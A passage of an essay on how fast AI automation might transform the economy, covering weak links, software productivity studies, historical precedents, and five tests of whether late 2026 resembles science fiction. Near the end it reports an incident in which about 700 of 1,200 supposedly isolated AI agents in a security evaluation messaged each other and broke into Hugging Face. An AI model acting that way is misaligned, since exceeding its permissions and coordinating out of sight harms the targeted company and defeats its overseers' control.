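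| Share of work that is instant | Output | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | |
| 10% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 13% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 14% |
| 40% | 1.67 | 17% |
| 50% | 2 | 20% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 25% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 33% |
| 80% | 5 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 100% |
| 99% | 100 | 900% |

Automating the first 50% of the work doubles output. Automating the next 40 percentage points multiplies it by five, and the next nine multiply it by ten. Early on, people still do most of the work, so automating another tenth of the original total reduces their work only slightly. When a fifth is left for them, automating the same amount halves their work.

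If the share of work automated rose by ten percentage points a year, annual growth would climb from 11% to 100% by the ninth year. A steady gain in that share would therefore produce super-exponential growth, as Altman claims a steady gain in capability would. But a steady gain in capability need not automate the same additional share of work each year. If each year's models automated half of the work still left to people, output would double every year, which is exponential growth. If a tenth of the work could never be automated, output could rise at most tenfold.

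The speed of the economic transition therefore depends largely on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that the transition can be slow only if AI that can do everything needs far more compute and data than AI that first speeds up growth. Suppose the last tasks need a million times the compute of the first. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, closing that gap takes under nine years. If it grows only 1.4-fold a year, closing the gap takes 41 years. How gradually economic growth speeds up thus also depends on the same inputs that keep capability rising.

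### Weak links

Economists call a task that limits total output a weak link. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. The quality of the other parts couldn't make up for their failure.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put a number on this dependence, called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how easily more of one kind of work can replace another. At σ = 0 the economy needs every kind in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or above, no kind is essential, and making even one of them infinitely productive makes output infinite. Below 1, if AI makes a share *s* of the economy (measured by cost) infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

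(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This equals 1/(1 − *s*) only when σ is one half. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the exponent 0.43.

| Share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of what labour earns) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

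The first row helps to check Altman's essay, in which he asks readers to imagine a million AI software engineers. If they made all software free, the American economy would gain 1 or 2%, unless the software helped to automate something else. The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for all cognitive work. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth.

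However, "nothing else changes" is a strong assumption, because it means that the people who used to do the automated work stay idle. If all the freed resources could move to the remaining two thirds of the economy, output there would rise by half, and the total gain would be 78% instead of 19%. That is an upper limit, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician. How quickly people change occupations could therefore matter as much to output as how quickly models improve.

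Computers provide the best historical evidence for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides for a talk by Jones (2026), puts information technology's share of the American economy at only about 3 to 4.5% since 1985. Computer prices fell so fast that spending on computers hardly grew as a share of the total, even as their use became widespread.

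Altman himself expects the price of land and other scarce resources to rise "even more dramatically" as other goods get cheaper, which is how a weak link affects prices. The journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang give the example of an economy that consists of writing essays and constructing buildings. They suggest that making the writing 100 times as fast might only double the size of the economy, because essays are a poor substitute for buildings.

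Past growth came mostly from automating new tasks rather than from improving machines on old ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American business had automated no further tasks after 1950, it would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at their historical rate. The estimate falls to 57% under a lower value of σ. Both figures rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

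They also simulate the future, with AI helping to produce both goods and ideas. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

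The two futures differ because of a threshold like the one for AI research. In the slower case, businesses automate 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and in the faster case 4%. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, growth becomes explosive above about 1.75%, so the slower case, which they call "business as usual", is just below the threshold. A small error in the historical estimate could put it above the threshold, although growth would still speed up very slowly at first.

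Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones's scenarios start automation too late. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. They disagree mainly about how soon AI can do the remaining work, and the historical rates in the simulations can't settle that. If agents could take over most office work within a few years, the economy would automate the remaining tasks much faster than 4% a year.

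Weak links don't delay harm the way they delay economic gains. Jones notes that breaking one link can damage a whole chain. An AI that excelled only at software might add little to GDP but still let someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### What has happened in software

Programmers adopted AI early, and researchers can count their output at each stage of the work. They write lines of code, bundle them into changes called commits, submit groups of commits for review as pull requests, and publish releases that people can install.

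*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

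| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, as we would expect if people still have to decide what to build, review it and publish it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the value that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. At that value, making the tasks that account for half the cost of software infinitely productive would raise output by only 26%, if nothing else changed.

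Autocomplete alone multiplied lines of code by 3.3 and releases by 1.1. The full set of tools multiplied lines of code by 17.3 and releases by 1.3. Better tools raised final output, but each additional release took far more extra code than the one before. So far, this is the opposite of what Altman's claim requires, though the curve for a substitute would also look unimpressive at this stage.

Demand may also limit how much gains in capability affect the economy. Developers added more new apps to the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. A larger share of them failed to attract even a modest audience. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover the good ones.

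Part of the effect the study measured may arise because people adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, although the study matched developers on their earlier activity and found no similar effect for tools without AI. The study also couldn't measure quality directly, and its data miss most of the software that companies write for their own use, where AI could save money without producing any new apps.

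*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives an inside account of code review at a company under a "2x mandate", where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

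Of every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. Afterwards there were 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. The company got past its weak link, human review, partly by letting more code through without it. This raises *s* quickly, but the figures don't measure whether more faults reached customers. A company has less freedom to do this where a fault could kill someone or the law requires a person's signature.

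Effects averaged over all programmers are much smaller than those for people who adopt every tool. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a dataset published in January, covers 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised code contributions by 3.6%. The US lead over other countries was modest and shrinking. The two studies use different methods and populations, so the gap between 3.6% and 180% more commits doesn't measure how much wider adoption could add.

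The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks remain. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and the rest becomes more valuable when scans get cheaper. He argues that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages, but automating all of them lowers wages, which he expects to happen to Uber drivers.

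Employment in an occupation can fall before AI automates all of its tasks. If AI automates 75% of the work, each worker can produce up to four times as much. With the full fourfold gain, employers need a quarter fewer workers if customers buy three times as much at the lower price, and a quarter more if customers buy five times as much. The same improvement in AI could therefore shrink one occupation and expand another.

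### Slow growth that changed society

A transformation is still possible at modest growth rates. The British industrial revolution is the clearest precedent. In *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992), Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found that income per head hardly grew from 1760 to 1780 and then rose by about half a percent a year or less until 1831. Earlier historians had put the rate after 1780 about three times as high.

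Even if income per head had grown 0.5% a year from 1760 to 1830, it would have reached only 1.4 times its starting level. Over the same period, the cotton industry grew roughly a hundredfold, and by 1840 the share of working men in agriculture had fallen from about half to under a third. Cotton added little to national income at first because it started as a small part of the economy, much like software today.

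Steam power took decades to add much to productivity growth. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) estimates that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, after engines had become much cheaper to run and railways had spread.

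The electrification of factories shows one reason for such delays. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations. Their share passed half only in the early 1920s. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the factory around the flow of work. Owners often waited to do this until it made sense to replace the old building.

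Small annual gains add up if they last.

| Annual growth | Years | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70 | 1.4 times |
| 2% | 50 | 2.7 times |
| 2% | 100 | 7.2 times |
| 2% | 150 | 19.5 times |

American income per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same for a while. Growth would then continue at its usual rate, which was enough to change almost every part of daily life over the past century.

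Income also doesn't measure everything that matters. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted research might give people decades more of healthy life, a gain that could be worth more to them than its effect on GDP.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The historical cases show that slow growth can transform a society, but not that AI will do so. Ramani and Wang stress that earlier transformations needed many things at once, including suitable institutions, and that historians of Britain's rise also point to coal and geography. We remember steam and electricity because they succeeded, but a technology with a small early effect may never have a large one.

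AI could also spread much faster than either of them. A mill owner had to buy an engine and fuel it, whereas a company can give an AI model to all its staff in a day through computers they already have. Falling prices also speed adoption. Reorganising work is still slow, as the reviewers' backlog shows, but AI may be able to help with that, which an electric motor couldn't.

Steam engines improved gradually over a century, but growth in the inputs behind AI may slow within a few years. If that happens before AI can do the remaining tasks, automation could stall at half of all work, when output would only have doubled. Companies would still need decades to reorganise around the models they already had, much as factories did with the electric motor.

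The largest difference is that earlier machines always left people with essential work. Better instruments and computers helped with research, but people still had to choose the questions and interpret the results. If AI and robots could do every task more cheaply than people, the 1 − *s* in the formula would reach zero. Land, energy and raw materials would still limit output, but human labour would not. No economy has come near complete automation, so two centuries of steady growth are weak evidence about its effects, though they are good evidence about partial automation.

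## How to judge whether a future is like science fiction

People who agree on every fact about a partly automated economy may still disagree about whether it resembles science fiction, because they apply different tests. Five common tests are whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form, whether the change is as large as the industrial revolution, whether economic growth becomes explosive, whether ordinary institutions still set the pace of change, and whether an informed person ten years earlier would have mistaken an accurate description for fiction.

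### Does civilisation recognisably continue?

This idea is older than modern AI. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly told a colleague that accelerating technology was approaching a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Fisher and Severini note that believers in such a "Singularity" regard him as the first to describe it.

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak turned the idea into a decision tree with five outcomes. They first ask whether AI fizzles out. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation will "recognizably continue", and then whether the result is good or bad.

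| World | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon and has a limited effect, like nuclear power |
| Futurama | Yes | A revolution "entirely comparable to the scientific, industrial, or information revolutions", mostly for the better |
| AI-Dystopia | Yes | A revolution of similar size, but "markedly for the worse" |
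| Singularia | No | AIs improve themselves and "act to us like benevolent gods" |
| Paperclipalypse | No | AIs "actively opposed to human existence or else indifferent to it" cause our extinction |

Even a change as large as the industrial revolution isn't enough to pass this test. In the Futurama scenario, for example, AI proves hard theorems and does much of the work of human experts, yet civilisation still recognisably continues.

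The tree also links some of the worlds to the cost of progress. AI-Fizzle could happen because costs rise too steeply with performance, while Singularia requires AI that no longer depends on "ever-growing resources of data and computation". The tree has no obvious place for an AI that still needs more chips and electricity for every improvement but, after decades of steady investment, does almost all work.

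The physicist John Preskill raised another awkward case when he asked where a world of cyborgs would belong. Aaronson replied that it could be part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether we consider life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither. So people could agree on what had happened to human bodies and still disagree about whether civilisation had continued.

Forecasters have tried to put probabilities on the five worlds. The table compares two dates for Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* with a separate prediction market, *Which AI future will we get?*

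| World | Metaculus, January 2025 | Metaculus, July 2025 | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 29.5% | 11.8% | 6% |
| Futurama | 30.8% | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 19.2% | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia | 12.8% | 20% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 7.7% | 16.5% | 30% |

In half a year, Metaculus forecasters raised the combined probability of the two worlds where civilisation doesn't recognisably continue from about 20% to 36%. On the prediction market it was 49%. But the market's creator warns that it is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and plans to use the traders' probabilities as a guide when deciding who won. Traders are therefore betting partly on what other traders will think, because nobody has defined "recognisably" precisely enough to settle the bet.

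### Is the change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution?

Holden Karnofsky proposed this test in 2016, when he ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He based the definition on AI's effect on society rather than its level of intelligence because AI could change the world without matching people at everything.

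Karnofsky also gave more concrete versions. One was AI that can do everything human scientists do unaided, and so develops a technology that causes such a transition. Another was AI that can do the tasks that account for most full-time jobs, or for over half of all wages, for about what it costs to employ people. A third was a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that causes a transition of the same size.

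Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone thought people were using the term "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they proposed three levels, all involving "practically irreversible" change. Narrowly transformative AI changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important parts of life and society, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's definition corresponds to this highest level.

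The test is hard to apply while the change is happening. British incomes grew very slowly in the early industrial revolution, so someone looking at national income in 1790 would have had little reason to compare the change with the invention of farming. Karnofsky's word "precipitates" adds to the difficulty, because the systems of 2026 might already have started a transition that historians will date to this decade, and nobody could yet confirm it.

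### Does growth become explosive?

Economic growth is easier to measure. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year for the world economy, about ten times the recent rate. At 3% a year, the economy doubles in 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in 2.6 years and grows almost 14-fold in a decade.

Reaching Davidson's threshold would require growth to rise by a factor of ten, which has happened before. For most of history, the world economy grew by far less than 0.3% a year. He argues that AI could allow another such rise by removing the limit that human population places on research and production.

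A numerical threshold makes the test clear, but it can still misclassify some futures. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because the country had begun to export oil. That growth was not like science fiction, which is one reason to apply the threshold to the whole world. The test can also miss futures that are like science fiction. Growth of 10% a year would double the world economy about every seven years but still fall far short of the threshold. A future in which AI wiped out humanity before raising output would not meet it either.

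### Do ordinary institutions still set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus instead on who controls the speed of change. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will remain a tool people can control, and that its effects will unfold over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects.

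"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes three processes: improving AI methods, developing useful products, and the slower process of adopting those products and changing organisations around them. Methods can improve in months, but hospitals, courts and factories take much longer to change because they have to test new systems, train staff, rewrite rules and decide who is liable for mistakes. In this view, a more capable model doesn't remove those delays.

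The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals had started using chatbots within a few years, often without waiting for their employers to reorganise. It also argued that AI could speed up its own development, and that a system much more capable than people might not remain a tool. Institutions would then no longer control the pace of the changes they had to respond to.

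In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both camps later agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that can do essentially everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it were deployed in the near future. They mainly disagree about whether it will arrive soon, so the dispute is again about the forecasts for research and automation.

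The test gives a strange result when institutions approve a complete transformation. Suppose AI takes over every job over eighty years, and a parliament votes for each step. Institutions set the pace throughout, so the outcome counts as normal even though nobody needs human labour any more. The atomic bomb is a historical example of the same problem, because governments controlled the pace of its development, yet science fiction had already described it. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and a government programme built real ones within seven years of the discovery of nuclear fission.

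### Would a true description have sounded like fiction?

The last test is whether the future would seem like science fiction to a person from the past. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson told students at MIT that AI now exceeds what many earlier science-fiction writers imagined, including in the depth of its emotional understanding. Yet people who use these systems every day rarely feel that they are living in science fiction.

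One reason is the shifting baseline, an idea the biologist Daniel Pauly introduced in 1995 to describe how each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal, and so fails to notice the full decline. People's baselines can shift much faster than that. In a 2019 paper, Frances Moore and colleagues studied more than two billion social media posts about weather in the United States and estimated that people judge whether a temperature is remarkable by comparing it with the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

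The same thing happens with AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) notes that most people dismissed language models in 2022, and that this is already hard to remember. In an early 2024 lecture, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson described how people considered chess the summit of human strategy until a computer beat Garry Kasparov. People then said that Go was much deeper, and after a computer won at Go, some said a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would impress them.

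To avoid this, we need to choose in advance whose expectations to judge by, and use a record of them from the time. Aaronson bet a friend $100 that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2026, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. A bet like this stops either side from claiming they expected the result all along, though it doesn't show how important the result is.

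A survey is a better test than one person's judgment. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, and 352 responded. Their median estimate for writing a high-school essay was 2026, but AI could do it several years earlier. They expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by around 2022, which was too early. Their estimate for AI that could choose and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was around 2060. A fixed panel can therefore find reality either more or less strange than it expected.

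The result also depends on whether the judge stays in one year or always comes from ten years earlier. Suppose a description sounds like fiction once capability is 15 points beyond what the judge knows, and capability rises by one point a year. A judge from ten years earlier is always 10 points behind, so the answer is "no" every year. A judge who stays in 2016 starts to answer "yes" in 2031. If the pace doubles to two points a year, the moving judge will answer "yes" five years after the change. The usual ten-year version of the test therefore detects fast progress but can miss any amount of slow progress.

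Even with a fixed judge, the test measures how surprising a future is rather than how important it is. In 2010, a true account of the 2020 pandemic lockdowns would have sounded like a film plot, although most of daily life later went back to normal. A nuclear war in 1975 would have ended much of civilisation, but it would not have sounded like fiction to an informed person in 1965, because they would already have feared one.

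### What slowness changes

How advanced a society becomes and how fast it gets there are separate questions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asks readers to imagine someone who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time a hundred times more slowly than everyone else, so that the 500 years feel like five. Little about daily life changes in the first year, but in the fourth, railways, the telegraph, electric light and aircraft appear within months of each other.

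The journey would be bewildering, but it ends in the England of 2020, which seemed ordinary to the people who had reached it at normal speed. In the 2024 lecture, Aaronson joked about a future in which AI "merely" changes human life this century by as much as the last 20,000 years did. The joke also depends on the difference between how much life changes and how fast. If such a change took another 20,000 years, each generation might hardly notice it.

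Slower progress gives people more time to adapt. If working lives last about 40 years and workers are spread evenly by age, about 2.5% of an occupation retires each year. An occupation that disappears over 40 years can therefore shrink through retirement alone if it stops hiring. If it disappears over five years, only about one worker in eight retires in that time, and the rest lose their jobs. Slower progress would also give legislators time to correct bad laws and researchers time to find the faults in one generation of AI before companies build the next.

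Slow progress doesn't change what the final technology can do or who owns it. Aaronson and Barak warn that AI could remove a central protection against oppression, people's ability to refuse to carry out orders. A government that replaced its soldiers and clerks with machines would have the same power whether that took five years or fifty. People may even be less likely to object to gradual change, because each step looks small.

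### Is there a middle ground?

Some people think the tests hardly matter because only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows down because it hits a natural limit or governments stop it. In the other, superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. The claim has come up in the animal welfare movement, where some advocates plan for a future with very advanced AI in which factory farms and today's political obstacles still exist.

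The argument starts from the idea that a machine with general intelligence could do any mental work better than people. It would replace campaigners, lobbyists and lawmakers' advisers, whereas a machine that only sped up research might invent cheap cultivated meat and leave campaigners to fight over the laws. If the more general machine also fitted centuries of research into a few years, it could develop technologies such as self-replicating space probes, and there would be little reason to expect today's farms or laws to survive.

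This is persuasive as a claim about AI that can do everything, but much weaker as a claim about the coming decades. "AI progress slows down" covers futures as different as a complete halt and slower progress that still automates half of all work in thirty years. The slower progress would change most people's lives without producing superintelligence, which is a middle ground the argument rules out.

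On the way to more capable AI, there could also be a long period when AI has automated some tasks but not all. If compute grows slowly, this period could last about 40 years, roughly a whole career. Institutions may persist throughout it. For example, Florida and Alabama banned the sale of cultivated meat in 2024, and both bans would stay in force even if the meat became cheaper to make.

People have to make decisions about schools, pensions and laws during the middle period, and a plan that assumes either no change or total change would serve them badly. Defenders of the two-future view could reply that this period is only a delay, and they may be right about the final outcome, but people still have to plan for the delay.

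### The tests applied to late 2026

The tests can disagree widely, as the facts from late 2026 show. AI has produced major mathematical results, AI agents have broken into computer systems without permission, and more than a billion people use AI chatbots every week. Yet unemployment and economic growth remain close to normal.

The mathematical claims need the most checking. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A mistake could still get through if the checking program had a bug or the code proved a slightly different statement from the real hypothesis.

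Independent groups have checked the result. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certify "both the statement and the proof". They ran several checkers, some of which come with a formal proof that they can't accept an invalid proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two tools matched the theorem to the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the proof file byte for byte.

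This is very strong evidence that the proof is correct. Zvi reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines within days, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it.

Other results have different levels of support. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports a machine proof of a conjecture about quantum computing that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The proof has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone through it and written their own explanation. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Researchers had long seen this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described these proofs only a day later, so they deserve less weight than results that others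 have checked.

The best-documented intrusion happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 joined the attack.

With these facts, the five tests give the following answers.

| Test | Does late 2026 resemble science fiction? | Main reason |
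|---|---|---|
| Civilisation no longer recognisably continues | No | Work, elections and markets go on much as before |
| Change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Not yet, except perhaps within mathematics | Most jobs and most of daily life have changed little |
| World economy grows by 30% a year | No | Growth is close to normal |
| Ordinary institutions no longer set the pace | Partly | They still control most uses of AI, but not the flow of proofs or every action of the agents |
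| A true description would have sounded like fiction ten years earlier | Yes | Experts in 2016 expected machine mathematics of this kind decades later |

Most of the facts fit Futurama, where AI proves hard theorems and people get used to it. The Hugging Face attack fits less well. Aaronson and Barak expected that in Futurama the vast majority of harm would come from human negligence or malice, and that people would limit what AI systems could do even if the systems behaved like adversaries. OpenAI may have been negligent in how it isolated the agents, but it didn't tell them to attack Hugging Face. Still, one incident doesn't make the world Singularia, where AIs no longer need human hardware or energy.

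AI's effect on mathematics may already meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest level. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that the field depends on a limited supply of good conjectures, which mathematicians replenish as they struggle with the old ones. If machines settle conjectures faster than people can form new ones, the change may be irreversible. But the same article says that the breakthroughs "don't matter for your life at all" at the moment, so they don't yet meet the wider revolution test.

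Growth can look explosive within a small part of the economy without affecting the total. Zvi notes that purchases made by AI agents rose 80-fold in three months from a tiny base. If they had started at 0.001% of the economy, they would make up only 0.08% of it.

The evidence on whether institutions are still in control is mixed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, hadn't decided by early December whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". They normally require publication and a two-year wait, whereas volunteers checked the Lean code in a day. The institute still controls its prize, but not how fast new proofs arrive. The July attack is stronger evidence against institutional control, because OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until about a week after the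 attack had ended.

The past-observer test gives the clearest "yes". Machine proofs of major theorems came more than thirty years earlier than the 2016 survey's estimate. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey asked about AI that also chooses its own theorems, while Alpöge chose the problem and guided the early work. But more recent observers were surprised too. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in the Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he had never expected to see even a weaker version of the hypothesis proved in his lifetime. OpenAI had announced a proof of that version six weeks before Alpöge's.

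Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected one around 2035. The mathematician Rich Schwartz had set his short story *The Fate of the Riemann Hypothesis* in 2035. In the story, a university has turned its mathematics department into an "AI-math group".

The baseline then shifted within weeks. On 15 November, Aaronson joked that his 2 October talk about machine proofs was from "ancient times", and he had already described himself as fatigued by the endless wonders. When someone at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. He wrote about the exchange the next day in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

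A judge from 2016 might find the rest of the description just as strange. Many people expected that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would also have transformed everything else. In a scenario from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI assigned to settle the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. But when the proof arrived, most people were still going to work as usual.

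Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, because he expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this possible but also describes a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggles to plan a wedding. The facts of late 2026 fit both views. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if agents made similar advances in work that a computer can't check as easily.

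Mathematics also has few of the weak links that hold back the economy. A proof needs no factory, licence or customer, and it has to be found only once. ENTER.CO reports that OpenAI's work on another famous problem, on the equations of fluid flow, cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel. A single answer at that price can astonish an observer from the past, but AI can't raise economic growth until millions of people can afford to use it for ordinary work.
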